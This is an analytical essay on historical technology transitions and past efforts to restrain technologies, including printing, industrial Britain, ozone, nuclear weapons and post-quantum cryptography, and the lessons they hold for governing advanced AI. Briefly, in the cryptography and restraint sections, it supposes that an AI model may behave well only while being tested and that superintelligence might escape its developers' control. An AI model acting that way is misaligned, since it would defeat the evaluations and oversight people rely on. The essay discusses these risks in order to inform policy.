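Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450. Dittmar found in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities. By 1500, printers had set up in about 200 of the more than 1,000 cities in Dittmar's data.

Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to rule out the possibility that printers might simply have chosen cities that were about to prosper. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get an early press whatever their prospects. The cities whose location gave them an early press still grew faster.

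Some of that growth may have come at other cities' expense, if merchants and craftsmen moved to places with printers. Dittmar notes that economists had found no effect of printing in data for whole economies. Most Europeans in 1500 were villagers who couldn't read, and their descendants gained mainly through later advances in science and schooling. Those gains are hard to date, but they took centuries rather than decades.

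The press also helped to divide the Church. *Printing and Protestants* (2014), by the economist Jared Rubin, also uses distance from Mainz, and estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. This is good evidence that printing spread the Reformation, but weaker evidence that it caused the wars that followed, because rulers also fought over territory and succession. The worst of these wars, the Thirty Years' War, killed several million people.

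Tyler Cowen counts these wars among the harms of printing and would still accept it "in a heartbeat". Most people alive today would probably agree, though the inhabitants of Magdeburg might not have, since imperial troops killed about 20,000 of them in 1631. The fighting ended in 1648 with a negotiated peace that gave Protestants and Catholics in the German lands legal protection from each other. So Europeans needed a deliberate settlement to live with one of printing's consequences, and they reached it two centuries after the invention.

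### Slow wages in industrial Britain

Writers on AI argue about the Industrial Revolution more than any other past transition. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers.

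Allen explains both halves with one mechanism. New machines made capital more profitable, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity. Rapid population growth prolonged the pause in wages, because each new worker needed equipment too. When Allen removes population growth from his model, the pause disappears. On this account, wages recovered because of investment, and reform contributed little.

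Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, challenges the size of the gap between output and wage growth. Using Allen's method, Crafts calculates that output per worker rose by 39% rather than 46%, and newer data give almost the same figure. Wage estimates vary far more, mainly because historians disagree about pay and prices.

| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
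| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data in Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest wage estimates, and Allen replies to Clark that even Clark's series contains a pause. The more important disagreement is about who got the money. Workers care how much food and rent their wages will cover, while employers compare wages with the price of the cloth the workers make. Because cloth became much cheaper relative to food, wages could take up about the same share of employers' income as before and still buy workers little more to eat. Crafts estimates that labour received 61% of national income in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. The share going to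 profits rose from 17% to 31%, but landowners' share fell by almost as much.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) uses these figures to argue that "the villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines", because war and tariffs on imported grain had made food expensive. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a think tank that favours faster innovation, adds bad harvests and war debts as causes. It also questions the phrase "Engels's pause" because of Engels's politics, but Allen coined the phrase.

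Crafts is probably right that factory owners as a class did not grow rich by taking a larger share from workers. Living standards still rose more slowly than output. By his figures, output per worker rose 44% between 1770 and 1840, while real wages rose only 27%.

Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that quickly raises productivity at workers' expense, because productivity grew so slowly at the time. In 1830 all the steam engines in Britain supplied about 165,000 horsepower, roughly as much as 1,000 modern cars. Optimists welcome this conclusion, but if the Industrial Revolution was too gradual to be a guide to rapid automation, they can't use it as reassurance either.

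### The weavers and the spinners

Averages don't show what happened to people whose trades disappeared. When machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, weavers who worked at home on handlooms had more work than ever. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then factories adopted the power loom, and by 1830 the weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence. Britain had 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850.

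Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the weavers changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book withdrawing that opinion. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from a technology when it creates new tasks for them or enough extra hiring elsewhere, and when they have bargaining power. The weavers had neither enough new work nor bargaining power. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the government actively prevented workers from bargaining together.

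In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider disputes historians' older view that the mechanisation of spinning was painless because weaving seemed to absorb the displaced workers. Around 1770, hand spinning employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women and children. By the 1830s factories had taken over the work. In a government survey of 1,563 parishes, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. As late as 1851, less than 1% of the population held the new factory jobs, and more than half of these workers were men and boys.

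The spinners seem to contradict The Economist's claim that technology has never spread fast enough to leave large numbers of people unemployed for a long time. Nobody can calculate an unemployment rate from the parish replies, and many women had combined spinning with farm work, so some lost only part of their income. But the losses lasted for decades, and Schneider thinks the episode may help explain why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its earlier level until the 1980s.

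### What reform added

Investment may have raised wages, but it didn't provide sewers. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) describes how life expectancy in England rose between about 1760 and 1820 and then hardly changed until the 1870s. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in large towns was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed local taxpayers who refused to pay for clean water and decent housing.

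Davenport thinks this account blames the industrial towns too much. The figure for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone. Deaths among young children also rose in the English countryside and in Stockholm, which was barely growing. A more dangerous form of scarlet fever explains much of this rise. Scarlet fever caused 13% of deaths among English children aged one to four in the 1850s and 2% in the 1890s, and it declined in both towns and the countryside. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* adds that English towns had been much deadlier before industry arrived. So factories caused less of the damage than people often assume. Part of the recovery came from the disease becoming milder, and reformers deserve less credit for that part.

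Height is also hard to interpret. British recruits and prisoners born in the middle of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born earlier, which suggests worse childhood conditions. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz object that the army relied on volunteers. When civilian jobs improve, fewer tall, healthy men enlist, so the average recruit gets shorter even if the population does not. Their critics reply that so many separate samples, of women as well as men, are unlikely to all be biased in the same direction.

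The case for reform is strongest in the towns after 1860. Chapman (2018), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900*, estimates that public investment explains about 30% of the fall in mortality. But towns with high death rates may have had more reason to build, which would hide some of the benefit. When Chapman uses earlier investment to correct for such problems, the estimate rises to as much as 60%. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* links sewers to lower mortality after 1880, and water supplies mainly to fewer deaths among infants and children before then. Most of the benefit came about a century after the first cotton mills. Private companies would probably have built too few sewers, because people who didn't pay for them would also have benefited.

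The effect of the Factory Acts on child labour is less clear. An Act of 1831 limited working hours but had no means of enforcement, according to the UK Parliament website. The Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and created inspectors. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), concluded that the Acts did not cause the long-term decline in child labour. In his view, new technology reduced the demand for children's work, and rising incomes meant fewer parents had to send their children to work.

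You and Tertzakian (2026), in *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution*, report findings that fit neither side's argument well. Factories used children more intensively until at least the middle of the century, although technology was improving, men's wages were rising and the Acts were in force. Child labour declined later, when wages were higher still, the laws were stricter and school had become compulsory, so the causes are hard to separate.

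The vote came too late to start the rise in wages. Real wages were growing by the 1840s, but most working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and most in the countryside could not until 1884. The vote may have helped them keep their share afterwards and press for schools and public health. Parliament did lower food prices earlier by repealing the grain tariffs in 1846, when few workers could vote. Allen's model reproduces the main trend in wages without the tariffs, so he suspects they made little difference.

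### The commercial internet

The internet is the closest of the four cases to AI, and light regulation only partly explains how it developed. The US Defense Department paid for the research network that preceded it and for the protocols that let any two computers exchange data. The National Science Foundation funded the main American backbone until 1995, when private carriers took over. CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, gave up its rights to the software in 1993, so anyone could build a website or a browser without paying a fee.

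After that, the US government mostly stood back. In 1996 Congress passed a law, known as Section 230, that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A year later the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. People could try out ideas without asking permission. Wikipedia, for example, could hardly have let strangers edit its articles if a court might have held it liable for everything they wrote.

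The IMF (2025) describes the productivity gains from information and communication technology as historically unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam. But Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that average real wages in Britain and the United States have been flat since the 1970s, while wage inequality has grown. The commercial internet arrived twenty years later, so it can't have started that trend, but it didn't reverse it either. Wage statistics do, however, miss much of the value of free maps and search engines.

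Several harms went uncorrected for a long time. The original email protocol could not reliably check who had sent a message, so spammers could write to millions of people at almost no cost. By 2010 most email was spam, though private filters eventually made this bearable. Companies also collected personal data under terms that few customers read, and the European Union's general privacy law took effect only in 2018, 23 years after the internet backbone was privatised. Software makers used licence terms to avoid liability for security flaws, which left their customers to bear the cost of break-ins.

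Email and the large social networks both grew up under light regulation, but email's shared standards had a lasting effect on competition by making it much easier for users to leave a bad provider. A person who changes email provider can still write to everyone they know, because all providers use the same protocols. The large social networks had no shared protocols, so anyone who left lost touch with the people who stayed.

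### What the record can tell us about AI

All this evidence comes from a civilisation that survived, and as Bostrom argued, survivors would see a reassuring record whatever their odds of survival had been. A similar bias affects how people judge past transitions. Foragers who lost their land to farming left few descendants to give their side, and the people who now judge the Industrial Revolution are those who inherited its wealth.

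We also can't compare any of these transitions with a planned version. Dittmar could measure the effect of printing because some cities had a press and others did not, but there was no second Britain that built its sewers in 1800 and let workers organise from the start. Those reforms might have spared a generation a great deal of misery. They might also have slowed growth, if Allen is right that high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. We can't infer from Britain's actual success which of these would have happened.

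The Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* calls the dispute over wage statistics perplexing, because the data are patchy and Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. The contrast with today gives some reason for optimism, since workers now start with protections that the weavers lacked, and a government that already pays unemployment benefits can raise them much faster than Parliament could have created them in 1820.

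A faster transition could cancel that advantage. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) stresses that invention, commercial scale and the adjustment of jobs were separate stages in earlier revolutions. Electric motors, for example, transformed factories only as firms redesigned their buildings and production around them. Such delays held back the benefits but gave people time to react. Britain took about sixty years to get from the first water-powered cotton mills to factory inspectors. If AI brought a comparable change in ten years, governments would have to act six times as fast to match even Britain's poor response.

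The most important difference from past transitions is how advanced AI could affect the value of human work. In Allen's account, wages recovered because the new machines needed people to run them, so each additional machine eventually made workers more valuable. Advanced AI could do most of that work itself, so investment in it might produce machines that compete with workers instead of equipment for them to use. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour.

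*AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that the gains from AI will go first to the owners of capital, large technology firms and highly skilled workers, and then spread through competition and falling costs, as in earlier waves of technology. Falling costs should help everyone who has money to spend, but in those earlier waves most people got that money by working. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxes on the tokens that AI systems process, warns of a second Engels' pause if workers lose their bargaining power. Even that comparison might be too hopeful, because the first pause ended when workers became more valuable.

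Optimists can reasonably answer that every earlier alarm also came with reasons for thinking that this time was different. In the 1960s many people feared that computers would cause mass unemployment. The Economist points out that mid-century job disruption was at times more than twice today's level, and people remember the period for its rising wages. Nearly every prediction of permanent mass unemployment since 1800 has been wrong.

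That record should make people sceptical of alarms about AI that can do only some jobs, however impressive it is. Past alarms were wrong largely because people could move to work that machines could not do, and new technology kept creating more of it. The record is much weaker evidence about AI that could also do most of the new work, because no earlier machine could come close to doing that. So the disagreement is mostly about whether and when such AI will arrive, which past wage data can't settle.

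The Economist accepts that mass unemployment could happen for the first time and suggests what to watch for. Income per person in the United States would grow by more than 2.5% a year, a pace that no leading economy has exceeded since 1300. Profits would jump while real wages stayed weak, and many industries would shed jobs at once, probably during a recession. These signs are sensible but may come late. If wages rise until shortly before they collapse, as in Korinek's simulation, a government that waited for wages to weaken would have little time to respond.

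## Past attempts to plan for or restrain a technology

If warning signs may come too late, governments would have to act before the harm appears. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts looked for people who had worked on other severe and unfamiliar dangers at least a decade ahead, with little support from other scientists and little chance to learn from mistakes. Many people who work on the risks of AI believe they are in that position.

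### A survey of early action

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each of some 20 cases, ranging from Swiss mountain fortifications to the year 2000 computer bug. He scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria:

- how many years ahead people acted
- how novel the threat was
- how severe it was
- how little the wider scientific community shared the concern
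- how complex a prediction the solution required
- whether the solution was useful only against that threat
- how little feedback people received while they worked on it

A high score means a case closely resembles work on AI risk. Korzekwa took a weighted average of the seven scores, giving almost half the weight to the number of years ahead and almost a quarter to feedback.

The cases averaged 5.6. For comparison, Korzekwa gave 7.24 to the physicist Leo Szilard, whose efforts AI Impacts had already studied in depth, and no new case scored higher. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had his patent on it kept secret. In 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing research on fission so that Nazi Germany could not use it. A group in Paris refused. The next year American journals began to hold papers back, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing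 that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, relied on scarce heavy water instead. The secrecy probably helped slow them down, but Szilard also urged the United States to start its own bomb project because he wanted it to get the bomb before Germany did.

The most interesting result is that people usually had plenty of feedback, which is why the cases averaged only 3.8 on that criterion. Even some preparations that looked like a single attempt had precedents. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and Swiss planners could watch other countries' wars. Korzekwa offers two readings. Feedback may be common in almost every field, in which case people preparing for advanced AI can expect some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because people might not get another chance after the first serious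 failure to control it.

We can't tell from the survey which reading is right, because its method is weak. The scores are one person's impressions after half an hour, and the cases came from web searches, friends and a bounty for good leads. Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80% above his low ones, and for more than half the cases the high estimate exceeded Szilard's score. The scores also measure how much a case resembles work on AI, not how often early action succeeds. Learning that requires looking at particular cases in more detail.

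### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Manufacturers disputed the theory, although DuPont, the largest, promised to stop production if sound evidence showed a danger. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did the same.

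CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, because other propellants were cheap, but there was no ready substitute for them in refrigerators. DuPont largely stopped looking for one around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when it seemed likely. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, before anybody had firmly established that CFCs had caused this "hole", 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to stop production almost completely by 1996.

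The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out unattractive. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them. But the treaty also had a much easier problem to solve than most, because the United States, which used the most CFCs, was expected to gain from cutting them even if no other country did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

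The ozone layer is now recovering. Susan Solomon and colleagues found in 2016 that the September ozone hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The treaty has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards. Anyone with the right instruments could detect the gas, even though inspectors had not found the factories. Neighbouring countries could not detect a secret AI training run by sampling the air.

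Barnett and colleagues could reply that CFCs were easy to give up because people could still keep food cold without them. That is true, but companies developed the substitutes largely because they expected governments to restrict CFCs. So the lack of a good substitute today doesn't prove that restraint will always mean giving up too much. For AI, a substitute would have to provide the cures and growth without the dangerous abilities, and nobody knows whether companies could make AI without those abilities nearly as useful.

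### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a truer test of whether people can control technology, because nothing else offers the same power. The first attempt to control them failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

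The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, which would have disarmed the Americans before they could tell whether anyone was cheating. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and halt its own project while its rival still had bombs and might later refuse to give them up. This was a clear case of the commitment problem. Historians still disagree about whether either government expected a deal. They did not reach one, even though only two countries really had to agree and both knew from Hiroshima what the weapon could do. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

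The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much less ambitious. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament. Every other country that joined would forgo nuclear weapons, accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963, President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade the number was seven or eight, and today it is nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

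The gap between Kennedy's figure and the real one does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was warning of a possibility so that people would prevent it. Many countries would never have built a bomb anyway, and others gave up because the United States protected or pressured them. Inspections also had serious weaknesses. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, most of the roughly thirty countries that have explored building nuclear weapons stopped.

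This record is better than one would expect from Barnett and colleagues' argument, though part of the explanation fits their view. States such as West Germany and Japan could rely on an American promise of protection instead of having their own bomb. The nuclear powers had no such substitute, and none of the original five has disarmed. Together with the newer nuclear states, they held about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, nearly twice as many as when the treaty opened for signature, and they still have about 12,000. Powerful states have evidently found it easier to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons than to limit their own. A treaty on superintelligence would require the United States and China to restrain themselves as well as stop other states from building it.

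### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and insert them into another. One planned experiment would have put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

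About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. Low-risk work needed only ordinary care, while riskier work required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would still postpone the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly lethal microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for everyone it funded, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants.

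The agency began to relax the rules within three years. Researchers had tested the main fear by giving mice bacteria that carried a virus's DNA, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Companies were soon using the technique to make human insulin. Asilomar is therefore a good example of a plan that allowed for its own revision. The restrictions did little harm and gave scientists time to gather evidence, and the agency then relaxed them to match what the scientists had learned.

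It is weaker evidence that restraint prevents disasters. No one has traced an epidemic to these experiments, but that would also be true if the danger had been tiny from the start, which now seems likely. The scientists gave up very little, since most of them expected to resume within a year or so. They also left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was secretly building a huge weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, in violation of a treaty it had signed. The scientists' agreement relied on their wanting each other's respect, and it had no influence on that programme.

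### Leaded petrol

In all these cases, people reacted fairly quickly once they understood the danger, but with leaded petrol they did not. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and American filling stations began selling petrol containing it two years later. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning after hallucinations and convulsions. Public health experts, including the physician Alice Hamilton, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison whole cities. In 1926, a government committee found no grounds for a ban but called for more research, most of which the industry funded for the next forty years.

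The doctor who led that research argued that everyone has some lead in their blood, and that a normal level must be harmless. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, kept finding contamination in his samples while measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead, so a "normal" level meant only that everybody had been exposed. Korzekwa gave Patterson a low score of 3.74 because Patterson was responding to harm people were already suffering.

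American regulators began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars needed to reduce smog. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles completely in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021, almost a century after Hamilton's warning.

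Leaded gasoline doesn't fit well with the theory that restraint depends on substitutes. Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol also prevented engine knock, but nobody could patent it, so it was much less profitable. A substitute helps only if the people who would have to adopt it have a reason to. Leaded gasoline harmed children who breathed its fumes, while the companies that profited from it also produced most of the evidence about its safety. AI companies are in a similar position today because they run many of the tests on their own models, although outside groups such as METR now check some of their work.

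### Encryption for a computer that did not exist

The best recent example of planning ahead comes from cryptography. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, whose security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve these problems. No such computer exists yet, but an enemy can record messages now and decrypt them once one is built.

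That makes the deadline earlier than it looks. Suppose a secret has to last ten years and replacing the old encryption takes eight. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in less than eighteen years, a replacement that starts now will come too late for some secrets. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

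The NSA announced in 2015 that it was preparing to move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began a public process to choose methods that a quantum computer could not break, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Cryptographers from many countries submitted candidates and attacked one another's. In 2022 two researchers broke a promising candidate in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in 2024. The two main ones rely on the fact that it is very hard to find certain short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The lattices they use have extra structure that makes them faster to use but might also help an attacker.

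AI then tested the plan much harder than the planners had expected. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how an AI model had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer lattice-based candidate for digital signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it. In November, an Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on structured lattices in general. Anthropic showed the attack to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication.

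CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the NIST standards survive the attack. The attack's advantage appears as the blocks of a lattice get larger, but the standards keep each block at size 256 and add more blocks for more security. Against even their weakest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks need fewer operations, but still far more than anyone could carry out. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

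CIRG, a group of academic and industry cryptographers, nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It recommends continuing the transition, combining methods that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, but it also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and called for a fresh look at its projections. Five weeks earlier, it had confirmed a timetable that allowed the old methods until 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

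The hurry comes mainly from a different set of discoveries. On 2 December, US agencies revealed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's new advice that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Bellovin notes that the NSA still accepts RSA with long keys, which suggests that AI has made no progress against it. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves.

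The planners were preparing for a quantum computer, but if Valsorda is right, AI first found a weakness that ordinary computers can exploit. Their work is still useful because the new standards use different mathematics from the curves they replace. This was partly luck, since AI could have broken the lattice-based designs instead. But the planners had also reduced their reliance on luck by publishing the designs, inviting attacks and keeping alternatives in reserve.

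Cryptographers could not wait for a working quantum computer to find the flaws in their designs, so they tested the designs by attacking them themselves. AI developers can test for dangerous capabilities and probe safeguards in a similar way, but they can test a system's aims less reliably, since a model may behave well only when it is being tested.

Replacing encryption is also much easier to agree on than slowing down AI, because an organisation that upgrades protects its own secrets whatever its competitors do, and gives up only money and effort. Even so, if everyone meets the 2035 deadline, the work will have taken about twenty years from the NSA's announcement.

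### Valuable technologies that societies declined

People sometimes hold back from a technology even though it would bring them large benefits. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, lists many examples, including nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She argues that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people assume. She mentions that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it killed about 500,000 people a year. She also says that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

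The penicillin story shows slowness more than restraint. Verfassungsblog gives another example, in which people in England left mechanised sawmills unused for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Such cases count against the idea that somebody will always seize an opportunity at once, but they don't show that a society can deliberately hold back a technology.

Three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger come closer to that. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises them:

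- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by reducing global warming, at about a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries banned it, and US safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The cost of such restrictions sometimes reaches tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
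- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers held the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Much of the restraint in all three cases came from social disapproval. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have lost its standing with doctors as well as its licence. Regulators also had an incentive to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Restraint also tended to reinforce itself. When countries built fewer reactors, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, so reactors remained expensive.

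These examples also show that restraint can be a mistake. If the estimates are right, people died because regulators were too cautious about vaccines and nuclear power. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are small could cite the same examples to warn that regulation harms promising technologies.

The main weakness of these examples of restraint is that it's unclear who would have profited. Society might gain trillions from cooling the planet, but no company could charge for it. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for nearly everything their models do.

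In a broader objection, Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they still had coal and gas, and could restrict cloning because it would take decades to give any country an advantage. They expect restraint to fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, for instance, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the software spread around the world within about five years.

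This objection is strong, because none of Grace's peaceful examples offered anything like the advantage that advanced AI might. But it would weaken if the people in charge came to believe that superintelligence would probably escape their control, since building it would no longer look like an advantage. Grace compares such a system to a machine that nobody makes because nobody wants what it does. Her argument would apply fully only if the danger were obvious to everyone able to build superintelligence, and at present even experts disagree about the danger.

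### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who had to act | Cost of restraint | Checking compliance | Visibility of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A few large producers and most governments | Low once substitutes existed | Fairly easy, since the gases can be measured in the air | Hidden until 1985 |
| Nuclear weapons | The two superpowers, then a few dozen other states | Very high without a powerful ally | Possible, with serious gaps | Obvious after Hiroshima |
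| Recombinant DNA | A small field of scientists | Low, mostly a delay of months | Informal at first, then through research grants | None observed |
| Leaded petrol | A few companies and their regulators | Low for society, high for the companies | Easy | Hidden for decades |
| Post-quantum encryption | Almost every large organisation | Moderate, with a direct benefit to whoever pays | Easy for one connection, hard for a whole organisation | Hidden, but predicted by mathematics |

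The success of restraint seems to depend more on what the actors had to give up than on how many there were. Almost every country eventually joined the ozone treaty, while two superpowers could not agree on the Baruch Plan. The sacrifice required of whoever makes the decision matters most, which is why lead stayed in use so long. Visible harm helped, but Asilomar produced restraint without it, and Hiroshima made both superpowers want the bomb more. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on only five famous cases.

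Advanced AI looks more like the nuclear case of 1946 than the ozone treaty, because there are few leading developers and restraint would mean giving up a great deal. Compliance would probably be harder to check than for CFCs, because a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts observes. There is also less room for error. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a rule that stopped nine projects out of ten might still fail. A rule that stopped most nuclear power stations, by contrast, would prevent most of their waste, because two stations produce about twice as much as one.

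### Before or after a crisis

Molecular biologists and cryptographers acted before anyone had suffered the harm they feared. Both groups had a technical argument that their colleagues could check, and they asked for measures that were fairly easy to adopt. More demanding measures generally came later. Most countries limited CFCs only after the discovery of the ozone hole, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis by six years.

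Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks that international talks on AI have stalled and that restarting them will probably take a serious disruption. It points out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. But crises don't always produce such agreements. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised how it handles such emergencies, but very few international rules followed. Covid killed at least 7 million people, and governments still have no strong system for managing the next pandemic together.

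According to Chatham House, lasting rules are more likely when the cause is clear, the harm affects all the major powers alike, the public trusts the experts, and suitable institutions already exist. Covid met almost none of these conditions, because governments argued about where it came from and competed for vaccines. The ozone hole met many more of them. Its cause became clear within a few years, it threatened everybody, and governments had signed a framework for negotiations two months before the hole's discovery became public.

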